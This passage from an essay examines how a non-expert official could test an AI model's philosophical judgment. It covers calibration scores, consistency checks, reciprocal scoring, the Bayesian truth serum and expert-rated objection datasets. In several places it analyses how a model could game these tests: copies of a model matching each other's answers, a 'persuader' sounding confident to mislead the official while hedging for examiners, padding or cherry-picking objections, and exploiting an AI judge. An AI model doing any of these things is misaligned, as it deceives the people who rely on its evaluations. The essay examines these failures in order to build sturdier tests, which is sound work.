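Consider a hundred claims, half of them true. One system gives every claim 50%. It is perfectly calibrated, since half of those claims are true, but it loses 0.5², or 0.25, on each, so its Brier score is 0.25. A second system picks a side on every claim, gives that side 80%, and is right 80% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated too, but its score is much better:

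$$0.8\times(0.2)^2+0.2\times(0.8)^2=0.16$$

A third system picks the same sides as the second but gives each a probability of 99%. Its overconfidence worsens its score to about 0.196, which is still better than the uninformed system's.

A test of calibration alone would therefore give full marks for permanent hedging. A system could also get full marks by giving 90% to each of nine platitudes and one contested falsehood. The Brier score, where lower is better, penalizes permanent hedging, because a system that always hedges never gets below 0.25. Platitudes improve a Brier score too, so the examiner has to choose the claims and give every system the same ones.

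The Brier score also rewards honesty. Someone who believes a claim is 70% likely can expect a penalty of 0.21 if she says so, and 0.25 if she says 90% to sound more impressive. But the score can reward honesty only if the claim is eventually shown to be true or false.

### What would "70%" mean?

Forecasters have plenty of outcomes. Automated systems can now write and filter more than a thousand forecasting questions at a time, and events settle many of them within months. But $o_i$ will never be available for the official's question. If she replaced it with the majority view among philosophers, she would be measuring how well a system predicts philosophers' opinions.

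The 70% is also ambiguous. If there is a true answer that people can't reach, the 70% is a degree of confidence that the claim is true, as in forecasting. But the question may have no true answer. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance that it has none, a 50% chance that equal weight is correct, and a 20% chance that unequal weight is correct. An examiner who expected the last two to add up to 100% would wrongly mark the model down, because the remaining 30% is the chance that neither is correct.

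On Carlsmith's account of philosophy as extending human concepts, the number could instead be the chance that people would accept equal weight after long reflection. That is at least a claim about an outcome, though nobody will observe it. Or the number could be a weight for making decisions, so that a hospital policy gives 70% of the weight to one view and 30% to the other. Such weights can be sensible or foolish, but they can't be calibrated, because they aren't predictions that could come true 70% of the time. A model could use "70%" in any of these senses, so the official has to say which one she wants before any test.

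### Catching contradictions without an answer key

Two answers can be inconsistent even when nobody knows which is wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) builds a general test on this fact. The examiner finds questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, asks the model each one separately, and checks whether its answers are related in that way. For example, a team can't win the World Cup without surviving the group stage, so a model that gives a team a 50% chance of winning should give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage.

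The official could try this herself by asking the model in one conversation how likely it is that the unborn should count equally, and in another how likely it is that they should not. Suppose it answers 60% both times. A gambler who trusted both numbers would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the first claim is true, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is false. He would spend $1.20, and exactly one ticket would win, so he would lose 20 cents either way. No bookmaker could ever settle these bets, but they show that the two probabilities can't both be right.

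Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this guaranteed loss into a score. They treat a model's probabilities as prices in a betting market, and calculate the largest profit that a trader could guarantee himself by trading against them. For a claim $x$ and its negation, with $F$ standing for the model's probability, that profit is

$$V=-2\log\left(\sqrt{F(x)\,(1-F(\neg x))}+\sqrt{(1-F(x))\,F(\neg x)}\right)$$

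The score is zero when the two probabilities add up to 100%. For 50% and 60% it is about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for failing the check. The official's pair, 60% and 60%, scores about 0.04. An error of the same size scores higher near certainty. For example, 89% and 1% miss 100% by ten points, just as 50% and 60% do, but they score about 0.057.

Other checks use the same idea. Rewording a question shouldn't change the answer. If a model gives 50% to one claim, and 80% to a second claim on the assumption that the first is true, it must give 40% to both being true. This last check, on conditional probabilities, catches a system that always answers 50%. Such a system passes the negation and rewording checks, but it would give 50% to both claims being true when its other two answers require 25%.

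Philosophy offers good material for such checks, because many of its puzzles consist of claims that look plausible one at a time but can't all be true. Here are three that bear on the official's question:

- A policy is wrong only if it makes someone worse off than they would otherwise have been.
- If a policy changes which people are born, it doesn't make those people worse off, since they would otherwise never have existed.
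- A policy that changes which people are born can be wrong because those people will live badly, even if it affects nobody else.

At most two of these three claims can be true, so their probabilities can add up to no more than 200%. If a model gives each claim 80% in separate conversations, the official can add the numbers, get 240%, and see that they are inconsistent. Her opponents would get the same total, so this score meets Nguyen's requirement that people who disagree about the philosophy can still agree on the result. Someone must confirm that the three claims conflict, but that is a question of logic and much easier than deciding which claim to give up.

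### What does consistency show?

Paleka and colleagues tested whether more consistent forecasters are more accurate. They questioned forecasters built on eight language models about events that happened after the models' training data ended, and compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score, a measure of forecasting error. On the conditional check, the correlation was 0.92 for questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 for questions written from news articles. The negation check was a much weaker guide to accuracy, with a correlation of 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second, where forecasters that contradicted themselves more were, if anything, more accurate. The sample was small, and some of the correlation probably arises because stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

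The same researchers showed how a system could pass without becoming more accurate. They built a forecaster that put related questions to a model and adjusted its answers to fit together better. The adjusted answers did better on the checks used to adjust them, but they were not reliably better on other checks or more accurate. Paleka and colleagues also cite earlier research on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common human falsehoods, which found little or no correlation between giving the same answer to reworded questions and giving the right one. That result may be more relevant to philosophy than the forecasting results, since a system that has learned a popular mistake will repeat it however the examiner phrases the question.

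A wrong view can also be coherent. A system could assign 95% probability to the claim that only people alive today matter, derive all its other answers from that, and pass every check, because the checks test only whether its answers fit together. A system trying to persuade could likewise adopt whatever moral theory suits its audience and apply it consistently. Passing is therefore evidence of some skill at logic, but little evidence that the system weighed the alternatives well.

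We learn more from failures, though even excellent systems fail occasionally. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human, on positions where rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game. Its evaluations of the original and transformed boards usually agreed closely, but in rare cases its estimate of the player's chance of winning changed by as much as 69 percentage points. One contradiction is therefore no reason to reject a system. The rate of contradictions is more informative, especially when the official can compare several systems on the same questions.

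The legal tests in the same paper come closest to disputed moral questions, because people often disagree about the right decision. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then altered the suspects' criminal records. In 78 cases, or 5%, the model denied bail at first but granted it when the record was worse. Another model, trained to detect human rights violations, gave nearly the same verdicts when the researchers reworded a randomly chosen fact. When they reworded the fact the model had given the most weight, it reversed half of its findings of no violation, so random rewording alone would have made it look far more stable than it was.

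These models are old, and newer ones contradict themselves less on some checks. In 2023, GPT-4 failed the negation check (missed by more than 20 points) on 10.9% of pairs, compared with 52.6% for GPT-3.5-turbo. But it still failed 58.8% of the time on a check of conditional probabilities. When Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, its failures on negation fell to 2.9%, but its failures on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. More recently, reinforcement learning on forecasting questions has brought a fairly small model close to much larger commercial ones in accuracy and calibration on events from May to August 2025. The training also made its long-term predictions more consistent, and the gain in calibration carried over to other benchmarks. All the accuracy and calibration results come from questions with known answers, so they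 don't establish whether similar results would hold in philosophy.

Philosophers also dispute some of the relations a check would rely on. Everyone agrees that a longer criminal record shouldn't help a suspect get bail, but population ethicists disagree about whether adding happy people to the world can make it worse, even though it may seem obvious that it can't. Someone might also reasonably react differently to "letting a patient die" and "withdrawing treatment", even when both describe the same act, because the phrases suggest different circumstances. Examiners can avoid this problem by using only relations that follow from logic and probability, but they will then have fewer checks.

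### Scoring answers against other careful answers

Consistency checks compare a system with itself, whereas Karger, Monrad and colleagues' *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) compares forecasters with one another. People with strong forecasting records are split into two independent groups, and each person is paid according to how close her answer is to the other group's median. She can't see the other group's answers but expects them to be careful, so her best strategy is to work out the truth and assume the others will come close to it.

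This plan works only if the others follow it too. Karger and colleagues give the example of Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must each estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if all three answers match. With no effort, each would answer zero. A quick search would suggest 100 million, and serious modelling 500 million. If all three answer zero, nobody can gain by changing their answer alone, and the same is true if they all answer 100 million. Karger and colleagues rule out these low-effort answers by assuming that everyone knows that at least one of the three always works hard, and that everyone believes hard work leads to the same answer. Under these assumptions, only 500 million is stable.

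The researchers tested the method on questions that did have outcomes. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online predicted Covid cases, the weather, oil prices and other things at the end of the month. One group competed for prizes based on actual accuracy. Another competed to come closest to a panel of "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records. A third group received prizes at random. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the third. On a second measure, which used the whole range of each prediction, the people matching the panel did slightly worse than those rewarded for accuracy. The paper was a preprint without peer review, but its large experiment suggests that ordinary people will try about as hard to match a careful panel as to match reality.

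The second study was closer to the official's situation. Two teams of a dozen proven forecasters estimated how various government policies would change the number of American Covid deaths. Nobody could check these estimates directly, because nobody could observe the same country both with and without a policy. The teams' estimates converged, and Karger and colleagues judge that the resulting recommendations hold up in hindsight. But the researchers could choose forecasters for their past accuracy, whereas an official who wanted a panel on duties to the unborn would have no such record and would have to use credentials again. The assumption that hard work leads to one answer is also much less plausible for philosophy, where decades of work have left experts divided.

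Reciprocal scoring could penalize good philosophy. Karger and colleagues consider a forecaster who knows something that the other team might miss, and who would therefore score better by ignoring it. Their remedy is to make the teams large. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But if the other team consists of 50 copies of one AI model, which either all find a new argument or all miss it, the chance that they miss it is still 90%. A system that had discovered the argument would then score better by leaving it out.

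Copies also make the lazy solutions easier to reach. Karger and colleagues worry that friends on opposite teams might secretly agree on their answers, and recommend keeping the teams anonymous. Anonymity wouldn't stop two copies of a model from giving matching answers, because they can do so without communicating. If the other team consists of human philosophers, a system can do well without considering any arguments by looking up the share of philosophers who accepted a view in a published survey and reporting it as its own probability.

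Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose using reciprocal scoring to judge explanations too, by having top forecasters predict which ones their peers will find insightful. This is closer to testing philosophical competence than predicting a number is, since two systems might both answer 70% for very different reasons. But the panel decides what counts as insightful, so a system that could charm the panel would still score well.

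### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

In 2004 the economist Drazen Prelec published a way to reward honest answers to questions with no checkable truth, which he called the *Bayesian truth serum*. It has been tried on more than philosophical puzzles: MIT's page *bayesian truth serum* lists projects on artistic judgments, chess, medical diagnoses and political forecasts. Each respondent chooses an answer and also predicts what share of the respondents will choose each answer. If respondent $r$ chooses answer $k$, her score is

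$$\log\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k}+\alpha\sum_j \bar{x}_j\log\frac{y_j^{\,r}}{\bar{x}_j}$$

where $\bar{x}_j$ is the share who actually chose answer $j$, $y_j^{\,r}$ is the share she predicted, and $\bar{y}_k$ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for $k$. The positive number $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. That term is zero if her predictions were exactly right and negative otherwise, so it rewards knowing what other people think. The first term rewards choosing an answer that is more common than people predicted.

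Suppose 40% of a large panel say that the unborn should count for less and 60% say that they should count equally, but everyone predicted 25% and 75%. With natural logarithms, the first term gives the minority log(0.40/0.25), or about 0.47, and the majority log(0.60/0.75), or about −0.22. The minority scores higher because its view is more common than everyone predicted.

The scoring rewards honesty because people's own opinions are evidence about how common those opinions are. Someone who thinks the unborn count for less knows that at least one person holds that view, so he should expect it to be a little more popular than its opponents expect. He should therefore expect others to underestimate its popularity, which makes his real opinion the answer with the best expected score.

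The argument depends on several assumptions. The panel must be so large that no respondent noticeably changes the shares. Respondents must start with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed and revise them by Bayes' rule. They must also treat their own opinions as independent draws from the population, and those with different opinions must draw different conclusions about what others think. Under these conditions, nobody can expect to gain by answering dishonestly if everyone else is honest. People meet these conditions only roughly, but the method may still encourage honesty if respondents believe that it does.

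Copies of one AI model break the independence assumption. If a thousand copies all give the same answer and predict that they will, the answer's actual and predicted shares are both 100%, and every copy scores log(1/1) + 0, which is 0. They would score the same if they had all given the opposite answer and predicted that. The score can't be used to tell a sincere model from a dishonest one, because the copies could not have held different views.

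A mixed panel is worse, because copies can make an answer more common than the panel predicted. Suppose ten of 100 people hold an unusual view, and all 100 correctly predict that 10% will choose it. Those ten then score zero on the first term. If 100 copies of a model that endorses the view join the panel, its share rises to 55%. The copies predict this, but the people still predict 10%. The geometric mean of the predictions is only about 23%, so everyone who chose the view gets about 0.85 from the first term, even though the view itself is no better than before. Models from different companies, trained on much the same text, would produce a weaker version of the same effect.

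An honest answer can still be wrong. In 2017, Prelec, Seung and McCoy adapted the method to find correct answers by choosing the answer that is more popular than people predict. For example, most people say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect most others to say yes, so "no" is more popular than predicted. The method works here because the people who know the truth also understand the common mistake. The same may be true in philosophy when trained philosophers know why a popular fallacy is tempting. It might not be true of a dispute between two expert camps, each of which thinks it understands the other's mistake.

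### How do people use stated confidence?

Most people will encounter a model's confidence as a tone of voice or a percentage on a screen. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) studied how people react to confident and unconfident witnesses. According to The Psychologist, participants in one experiment first found a confident witness to a car accident more credible than an unconfident one. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident witness more credible. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney suggest that people take confidence as a sign of accuracy until they have evidence of how well the two match. The ability to use such evidence seems to develop with age. In the experiments in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults discredited badly calibrated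 informants, but children aged five and six did not.

That is encouraging for the official only if someone discovers the error. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tested what happens when nobody does. Participants guessed people's weights from photographs and could revise each guess after hearing a fictional adviser's advice. Some advisers claimed about 95% confidence and others about 30%. In the trials where they stated their confidence, some advisers in each group were always right and others were always wrong.

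In the first study, 184 participants learned the true weight after each of the five photographs for which the adviser stated a confidence level. They gave confident but wrong advisers the lowest credibility ratings, 2.23 on average, compared with 2.84 for advisers who were wrong but unconfident. In the second study, some of the 377 participants received no feedback on accuracy. Of those, participants with confident advisers moved their guesses 93% of the way towards the advice on average, and those with unconfident advisers moved 60% of the way, regardless of whether the adviser was right.

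Other participants could give up a lottery ticket, a small part of their possible winnings, to get feedback. Only 35% of those with a confident adviser ever did so, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one. Confidence therefore made people less likely to find out whether it was deserved. The participants who never got feedback were also the ones swayed by confidence. They moved 83% of the way towards confident advice but only 42% of the way towards unconfident advice.

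The official gets no feedback on conceptual questions, so she is closest to the participants who received none. A persuader would do best to sound confident with her and to hedge with an examiner who scores only calibration. It could also gain her trust more subtly by admitting doubt about small factual points that she can look up, then speaking firmly about the unborn. The witness experiments suggest that people would give it credit for knowing its limits, even though the doubts it admitted were unrelated to the claim that matters.

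Consistency checks could give her some of the missing feedback. She can learn that last week the model gave 60% to each of two claims that can't both be true, even though she can't learn that it was wrong about the unborn. None of these experiments tested whether people lose trust in a confident adviser after seeing such a contradiction rather than a factual error. If they do, ministries could publish these contradictions alongside a model's answers, as long as they chose the questions themselves and didn't show them to the developers beforehand.

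## Does anticipating objections show philosophical ability?

Consistency checks can reveal conflicts among a model's answers, but a model can pass them without understanding why anyone would disagree with it. Competent philosophers usually know where an argument is weakest, including when it is their own. So the official could give the model an argument about whether people not yet born should count equally and ask what objections good critics would raise, rather than asking for the model's own view. She could then compare its answer with the objections good critics do raise.

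### Why are objections easier to assess than conclusions?

Philosophers have settled few of their big debates, but people on both sides often agree about which arguments matter. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) is based on this observation.

In their example, Alice proposes utilitarianism. Bob could object that consequences aren't all that matters, and cite the trolley problem, a family of cases in which someone can save several people from a runaway tram, but only if one other person dies. People's reactions to these cases seem to depend on how that person dies as well as on how many survive. Bob could also object that utilitarianism has problems when amounts of welfare are infinite. Supporters and critics of utilitarianism can agree that the trolley objection is more central, that the infinity objection is harder to dispute, and that the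 infinity objection is nearly irrelevant if Alice limited her claim to finite cases. An objection is therefore easiest to judge alongside the text it responds to.

Such judgments could help a non-expert indirectly, by letting her infer expertise from performance, as Goldman suggested for debates. Goldman then infers that the expert's conclusion is more likely to be right. This second inference is shaky in philosophy, where experts reach opposite conclusions, but it isn't needed to recognize competence.

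In a live debate, the speaker's manner might still sway the official. Goldman cites Scott Brewer's point that manner is an especially bad guide where people pay well for it, as in the courts. A written prediction of other people's objections can be scored without considering manner.

### A sealed list

The official could test the model by obtaining an unpublished paper on duties to people not yet born and asking the model to list the best objections to it in order of importance. A notary keeps the list. Several philosophers, some who accept the paper's conclusion and some who reject it, then write their own objections without seeing the model's or each other's. Afterwards they read the model's list and judge which of its objections are sound.

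Two numbers summarize the result. *Recall* is the share of the experts' objections that the model foresaw, and *precision* is the share of the model's objections that the experts judge sound. Suppose three philosophers produce ten different objections between them, and the model lists eight. Four of the model's objections match ones the philosophers wrote, so recall is 4/10, or 40%. The philosophers judge those four sound, along with two that none of them had thought of, so precision is 6/8, or 75%.

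Someone has to decide when two objections match. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) counts two criticisms as matching if they attack the same part of a paper and find the same fault with it. That definition would work here. If one reviewer says that a chart lacks error bars and another says that its colours are hard to read, their criticisms have the same target but don't match. A philosophical equivalent would be two critics who both attack an argument's second premise, one for being false and the other for being ambiguous.

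The official can't tell whether 40% is good until she knows how well a person would do. She could have a fourth philosopher write a list under the same conditions as the model, then score it the same way. She also needs more than one paper. With ten objections, a recall of 40% has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so luck could easily account for the difference between a good system and a mediocre one. With 200 objections from twenty papers, the standard error falls to about 3.5 points, if the objections are roughly independent.

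This test still depends on experts, but they only need to agree on whether an objection is a good one, which is easier than reaching a verdict on the unborn. The official's political opponents can help choose the experts.

### How well do experts agree about objections?

The dataset that Cooper and colleagues built shows how much agreement she could expect. It contains 951 critiques of 442 positions on subjects including ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. The positions come from books, coursework, blogs and other sources, and AI models wrote 478 of the critiques. Raters gave each critique seven scores between 0 and 1:

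| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position depends on the claims under attack |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down its meaning |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing to the criticism |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one point |
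| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

Suppose a position gives two independent reasons for a conclusion, each with a 50% chance of being true, and either would be enough. The conclusion then has a 75% chance of being true. Refuting one reason lowers that to 50%, a drop of one third, so under the rubric a critique of that reason alone has a centrality of 1/3. If the critique only half refutes the reason, its strength is 0.5. Multiplying centrality by strength gives 1/6, which is roughly how much of the position the critique refutes.

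When scoring a critique's strength, raters give no credit for appeals to authority, such as the remark that most philosophers reject the position, or for points that anyone holding the position would already have taken into account. If the position is ambiguous, they judge the critique mainly against the plausible reading on which it does worst. These rules make it harder for a critique that merely sounds good to earn a high score.

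Emery Cooper rated 946 of the critiques, and five other people rated smaller numbers. Short critiques took about five to fifteen minutes each to rate. To measure agreement, four raters independently scored the same 52 critiques, and two others scored some of them. The group then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing their differences. Raters were told to change a score only because of a consideration someone had raised, not merely because others disagreed.

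The researchers measured disagreement with a weighted average of the differences between two people's scores, with half the weight on the overall score. Depending on the rater, scores differed from the group's final average by 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and by 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. Some of that agreement is automatic, since each rater's own scores are part of the average, and people who talk for eight hours may converge for social reasons. But the raters largely agreed about the strength of one critique even though they disagreed about whether its conclusion was correct, and the official's test depends on that kind of agreement.

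Three large disagreements remained. One was over a critique of the claim that poverty doesn't make people less free because only other people's active interference can do that. The critique's argument is that it would be odd to call someone unfree to walk if his government removed his legs at birth, but not if he was born without them. Its overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78 because the raters differed on how convincing the comparison was. The official's question involves many such appeals to intuition, so her experts would probably disagree about some objections too. Cooper and colleagues found that differences of interpretation caused disagreement much more often, though they accept that other raters might have produced different results. Their raters worked together and shared a rubric, so philosophers from rival schools would probably agree less.

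### How well do AI models judge objections?

The dataset tests whether a model can tell good objections from bad ones, not whether it can think of objections itself. The model must be able to tell them apart for its ranked list to mean anything.

Cooper and colleagues asked 2025 models for an overall score for each critique, then compared pairs of critiques of the same position. If the human scores are $r_i$ and $r_j$, with $r_i$ the higher, and the model's are $\hat r_i$ and $\hat r_j$, the loss on the pair is

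$$L_{ij}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \hat r_i>\hat r_j\\ (r_i-r_j)/2 & \text{if } \hat r_i=\hat r_j\\ r_i-r_j & \text{if } \hat r_i<\hat r_j\end{cases}$$

Reversing two critiques that the human scored 0.45 and 0.43 therefore gives a loss of only 0.02, while reversing an excellent critique and a worthless one gives a loss of nearly 1. Averaged over positions, GPT-5 had the lowest loss, 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. Random ratings have about half the maximum possible loss, so the maximum is about 0.35, and GPT-5's loss was a little under a quarter of that.

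GPT-5 matched Cooper's ratings less closely than another expert did. On the 209 critiques that both Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld rated, Oesterheld's scores differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139, and GPT-5's differed from them by 0.208. These figures use the weighted average of score differences described above, so they can't be compared with the 0.080. GPT-5 also did worse than each of two other experts, though the researchers concluded that the best models were getting close to expert performance.

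Those results may overstate the models' ability. The critiques written by AI models were disproportionately weak, while the long ones written by the researchers were almost always strong, so a model could score well by recognizing who wrote each critique. The raters didn't see the source, but they could often guess it. Many positions also had only one critique, or only bad ones, which left fewer useful pairs for the ranking.

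"Thinking" modes, in which a model reasons at length before it answers, made little difference. With thinking, Claude Opus 4.1's ranking loss fell from 0.090 to 0.086, but Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. The researchers' best guess is that training on mathematics and code doesn't carry over to conceptual questions. But the prompt told every model to reason step by step, so even the versions without thinking did some reasoning in their answers.

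### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One of the worst mistakes by Claude Opus 4, a leading model of 2025, shows how a bad objection can sound like a good one. The position concerns the gap between "is" and "ought", the idea that nobody can derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. It claims to bridge the gap like this:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
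3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The first premise is about what someone believes, and the second is that her beliefs are true, so both appear to be factual.

According to one critique, the argument fails because premise 1 already contains an "ought". Three experts gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9, with full marks for correctness, and explained that smuggling an "ought" into a premise is a well-known fallacy.

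Premise 1 contains the word "ought", but it only reports a belief. Someone who thinks that morality is nonsense could accept it, just as an atheist can accept that the Pope believes in God. The critique sounds right because it describes a well-known fallacy, and many attempts to derive an "ought" from an "is" do hide a moral claim in a premise.

The moral claim is in premise 2. If everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true, including her moral beliefs, then whenever she believes that someone ought to do something, he ought to do it. Nobody who thinks that morality is nonsense could accept premise 2 once they knew what she believed about Bertie. Another critique in the dataset makes this point, and the same three experts scored it between 0.95 and 1.

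According to both critiques, the argument is valid but one premise contains a hidden "ought". They differ only in which premise that is. A reader who judged by tone, or by how familiar the objection was, would have no reason to prefer either. The official could probably follow the explanation if somebody gave it to her, but the model's confident account of the fallacy might well have satisfied her before then.

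On the weighted measure, this mistake gives Claude Opus 4 an error of about 0.73 relative to Cooper's scores, three times its average of 0.242. Cooper and colleagues call it a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong conclusion without thinking much. Showing a model worked examples first made it reason more thoroughly and avoid some but not all of these failures.

### Have newer models improved?

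By August 2026, the dataset had grown to 560 positions and 1,461 critiques. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines it with consistency checks and a set of questions on decision theory. The objections make up 60% of the index. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, explains that the score for that part is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100. Because the experts don't agree perfectly with one another, a model with ideal judgment would score about 85.

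Claude Opus 5 scored highest of the models tested by 10 August 2026, with 73.6 on the overall index. The researchers put the ceiling for that score at about 91. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and the researchers loosely estimated that models would start to reach the ceiling for judging objections in about a year. Anthropic, which makes Claude, collaborated on the index. The dataset is private, which makes developers less likely to train on the answers, but outsiders have to request access to check the results.

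*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, also from August 2026, reports a ranking loss for Claude Opus 4.8 of 0.050 when it reasoned before answering and 0.065 when it answered immediately. Both look better than GPT-5's 0.080, but they come from a small trial on different critiques. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), which uses the dataset to test other models, likewise treats losses obtained with different prompts as not comparable. Still, newer models are very probably better at this than those of 2025, and the Aunt Dahlia mistake shouldn't be taken as typical of them.

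Smaller models still sometimes give high scores to poor critiques, which matters if the official is considering replacing her experts with an AI judge. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that, among critiques the human expert had scored 0.1 or lower, the open model Qwen 3.6-27B gave 0.9 or more to 29% of those written by AI models and 10% of those written by people. Part of the difference may arise because the researchers deliberately included some critiques that AI judges had overrated. After training on the experts' scores, Qwen gave none of these critiques 0.9 or more, and its overall improvement persisted when the researchers reworded the critiques. However, the researchers expect that a model trained to get high scores from such a judge would exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of reasoning better.

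### Do AI reviewers find what human reviewers find?

Peer review of scientific papers is the closest large-scale comparison to the sealed list, because journals collect objections from several experts who work separately. Kim and colleagues asked GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro to review 82 papers with public human reviews from *Nature* and related journals. The models reviewed the same versions as the human reviewers and could make up to five criticisms each. Forty-five scientists then spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms by people and AI models.

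Recall was low for both AI models and human reviewers. On average, a single AI model made 27.1% of the criticisms that a given human reviewer had made, and another human reviewer made 25.8%. A recall of 40% in the official's test could therefore be very good, though the figures aren't directly comparable because hers pools several experts. The models did better on the human criticisms that scientists had rated correct, significant and well supported, and one model covered 36.3% of these.

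AI models were better at finding the weak part of a paper than at identifying what was wrong with that part. When a human criticized part of a paper, a single model also criticized that part in 64.2% of cases, and another human did so in 43.8%. Counting any criticism of the same part as a match would therefore have made the models look much better than human reviewers, when they were about level.

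The scientists judged 92.3% of the criticisms by each paper's best human reviewer to be correct, compared with 79.1% for the worst human reviewer and 82% to 86% for the AI models. But when a criticism also had to be significant and well supported, 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms qualified, compared with 48.2% of the best human reviewer's. The other two models were about level with the best human reviewer. The limit of five criticisms may have helped the AI models by discouraging trivial ones. Human reviews had no limit and averaged nearly nine criticisms.

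Three AI reviewers are less useful than three experts would be. Kim and colleagues found that 21% of the pairs matched when they compared criticisms by two different AI models, versus about 3% for two humans. Together, the three models made only 46.3% of a human reviewer's criticisms. The models also shared weaknesses, such as not knowing a subfield's conventions, losing track of long documents and exaggerating minor faults.

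None of these papers was about philosophy, and many criticisms of scientific papers can be checked by reading the methods or running the code. The researchers blocked the models from looking up the published papers, but some had been public since 2020, so the models may have been trained on them or their reviews. The official's unpublished paper would avoid this problem.

### How could a system fake a good list?

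A system could pad its list until it happened to include most of what the experts wrote. Suppose another model lists 40 objections to the same paper, which include seven of the ten that the philosophers raised, but only 12 of the 40 are sound. Its recall is 70%, which looks much better than the first model's 40%, but its precision is only 30%. A standard way to combine the two numbers is the F1 score:

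$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

The first model scores 0.52 and the padded list scores 0.42.

Something like this happens in practice without any intention to deceive. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) finds that a GPT model raised a median of 36 concerns per review, compared with 11 for human reviewers. The model covered more of the human reviewers' concerns than other humans did, but most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the number of concerns. A limit of five objections, as in Kim and colleagues' study, would prevent padding and show which objections a model selects as its best.

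A system could also choose objections that are easy to answer. The risk is greater when it is defending its own proposal, as in the six pages the official received. An essay that raises four objections and answers them all looks fair and thorough even if it leaves out the harder ones. The sealed list helps because the experts choose which objections the model should have foreseen. The official can also ask them to score how serious each one is.

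Suppose two of the ten objections are serious, with scores of 0.9 and 0.7, and the other eight are minor, with scores of 0.1 each, for a total of 2.4. A model that predicts four of the minor objections has a recall of 40% but covers only 0.4 of the 2.4, or 17%. A model that predicts only the two serious ones has a recall of 20% but covers 1.6 of the 2.4, or 67%. The weighted figure is the better guide to competence, even though experts agree less about seriousness than about correctness. In Kim and colleagues' study, two scientists rating the same criticism agreed 86% of the time on whether it was correct but only 60% on how significant it was.

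Recitation is harder to prevent. An unpublished paper about the unborn will probably use some familiar arguments, and a model could recall the standard objections to them, which may well be sound, without understanding the paper. To measure how many of the experts' objections the model can produce from recall alone, the official could give it only the paper's topic and conclusion and ask it to list likely objections. Only the objections it adds after reading the whole paper count as evidence that it can criticize a new argument.

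She could also ask a philosopher to write two versions of the paper, one of which avoids a famous objection without saying so. For example, limiting Alice's utilitarian claim to finite cases makes the infinity objection irrelevant. A system that only recites known objections will probably raise the objection against both versions, while a competent one should raise it only where it applies. The Aunt Dahlia argument tests for this too, because the standard objection applies to it only if the critic directs it at the right premise.

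Even with these precautions, a system could do well on recall by learning to predict what philosophers write in reviews. That takes some skill, but it would miss whatever philosophers usually miss. Sound objections that no expert raised are therefore especially informative, since an imitator would find them harder to produce reliably. In Kim and colleagues' study, 26% of the AI models' criticisms had no human counterpart, and scientists judged 82% of those correct.

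Those objections also give a persuader its best chance to mislead the experts, because the experts read them before deciding whether they are sound. The official could mix them with objections written by people, have someone rewrite them all in the same plain style, and accept one only if philosophers on both sides of the dispute rate it highly. A clever but worthless objection might still get through, but it would have to fool people trained to find the flaw, including some who want to find one.

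## Does stating an opposing view convincingly show understanding?

A critic can raise good objections to a view and still have little idea why anybody holds it. John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century British philosopher, thought that such a critic hardly understood his own position: "He who knows only his own side of the case knows little of that." The economist Bryan Caplan quoted the line on the economics website Econlib (2011) and proposed a test of whether someone meets Mill's standard. His *ideological Turing test* adapts the Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass for a human in conversation. In Caplan's version, a person tries to state an opposing view so well that people who hold it take him for one of their own.

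The official could give this test to the model that wrote her six pages. The model rejected both the view that people not yet born deserve equal weight and the view that they deserve less. If the people who hold those views don't recognize them in the model's account, it probably didn't understand what it was rejecting.

### One pretender among six

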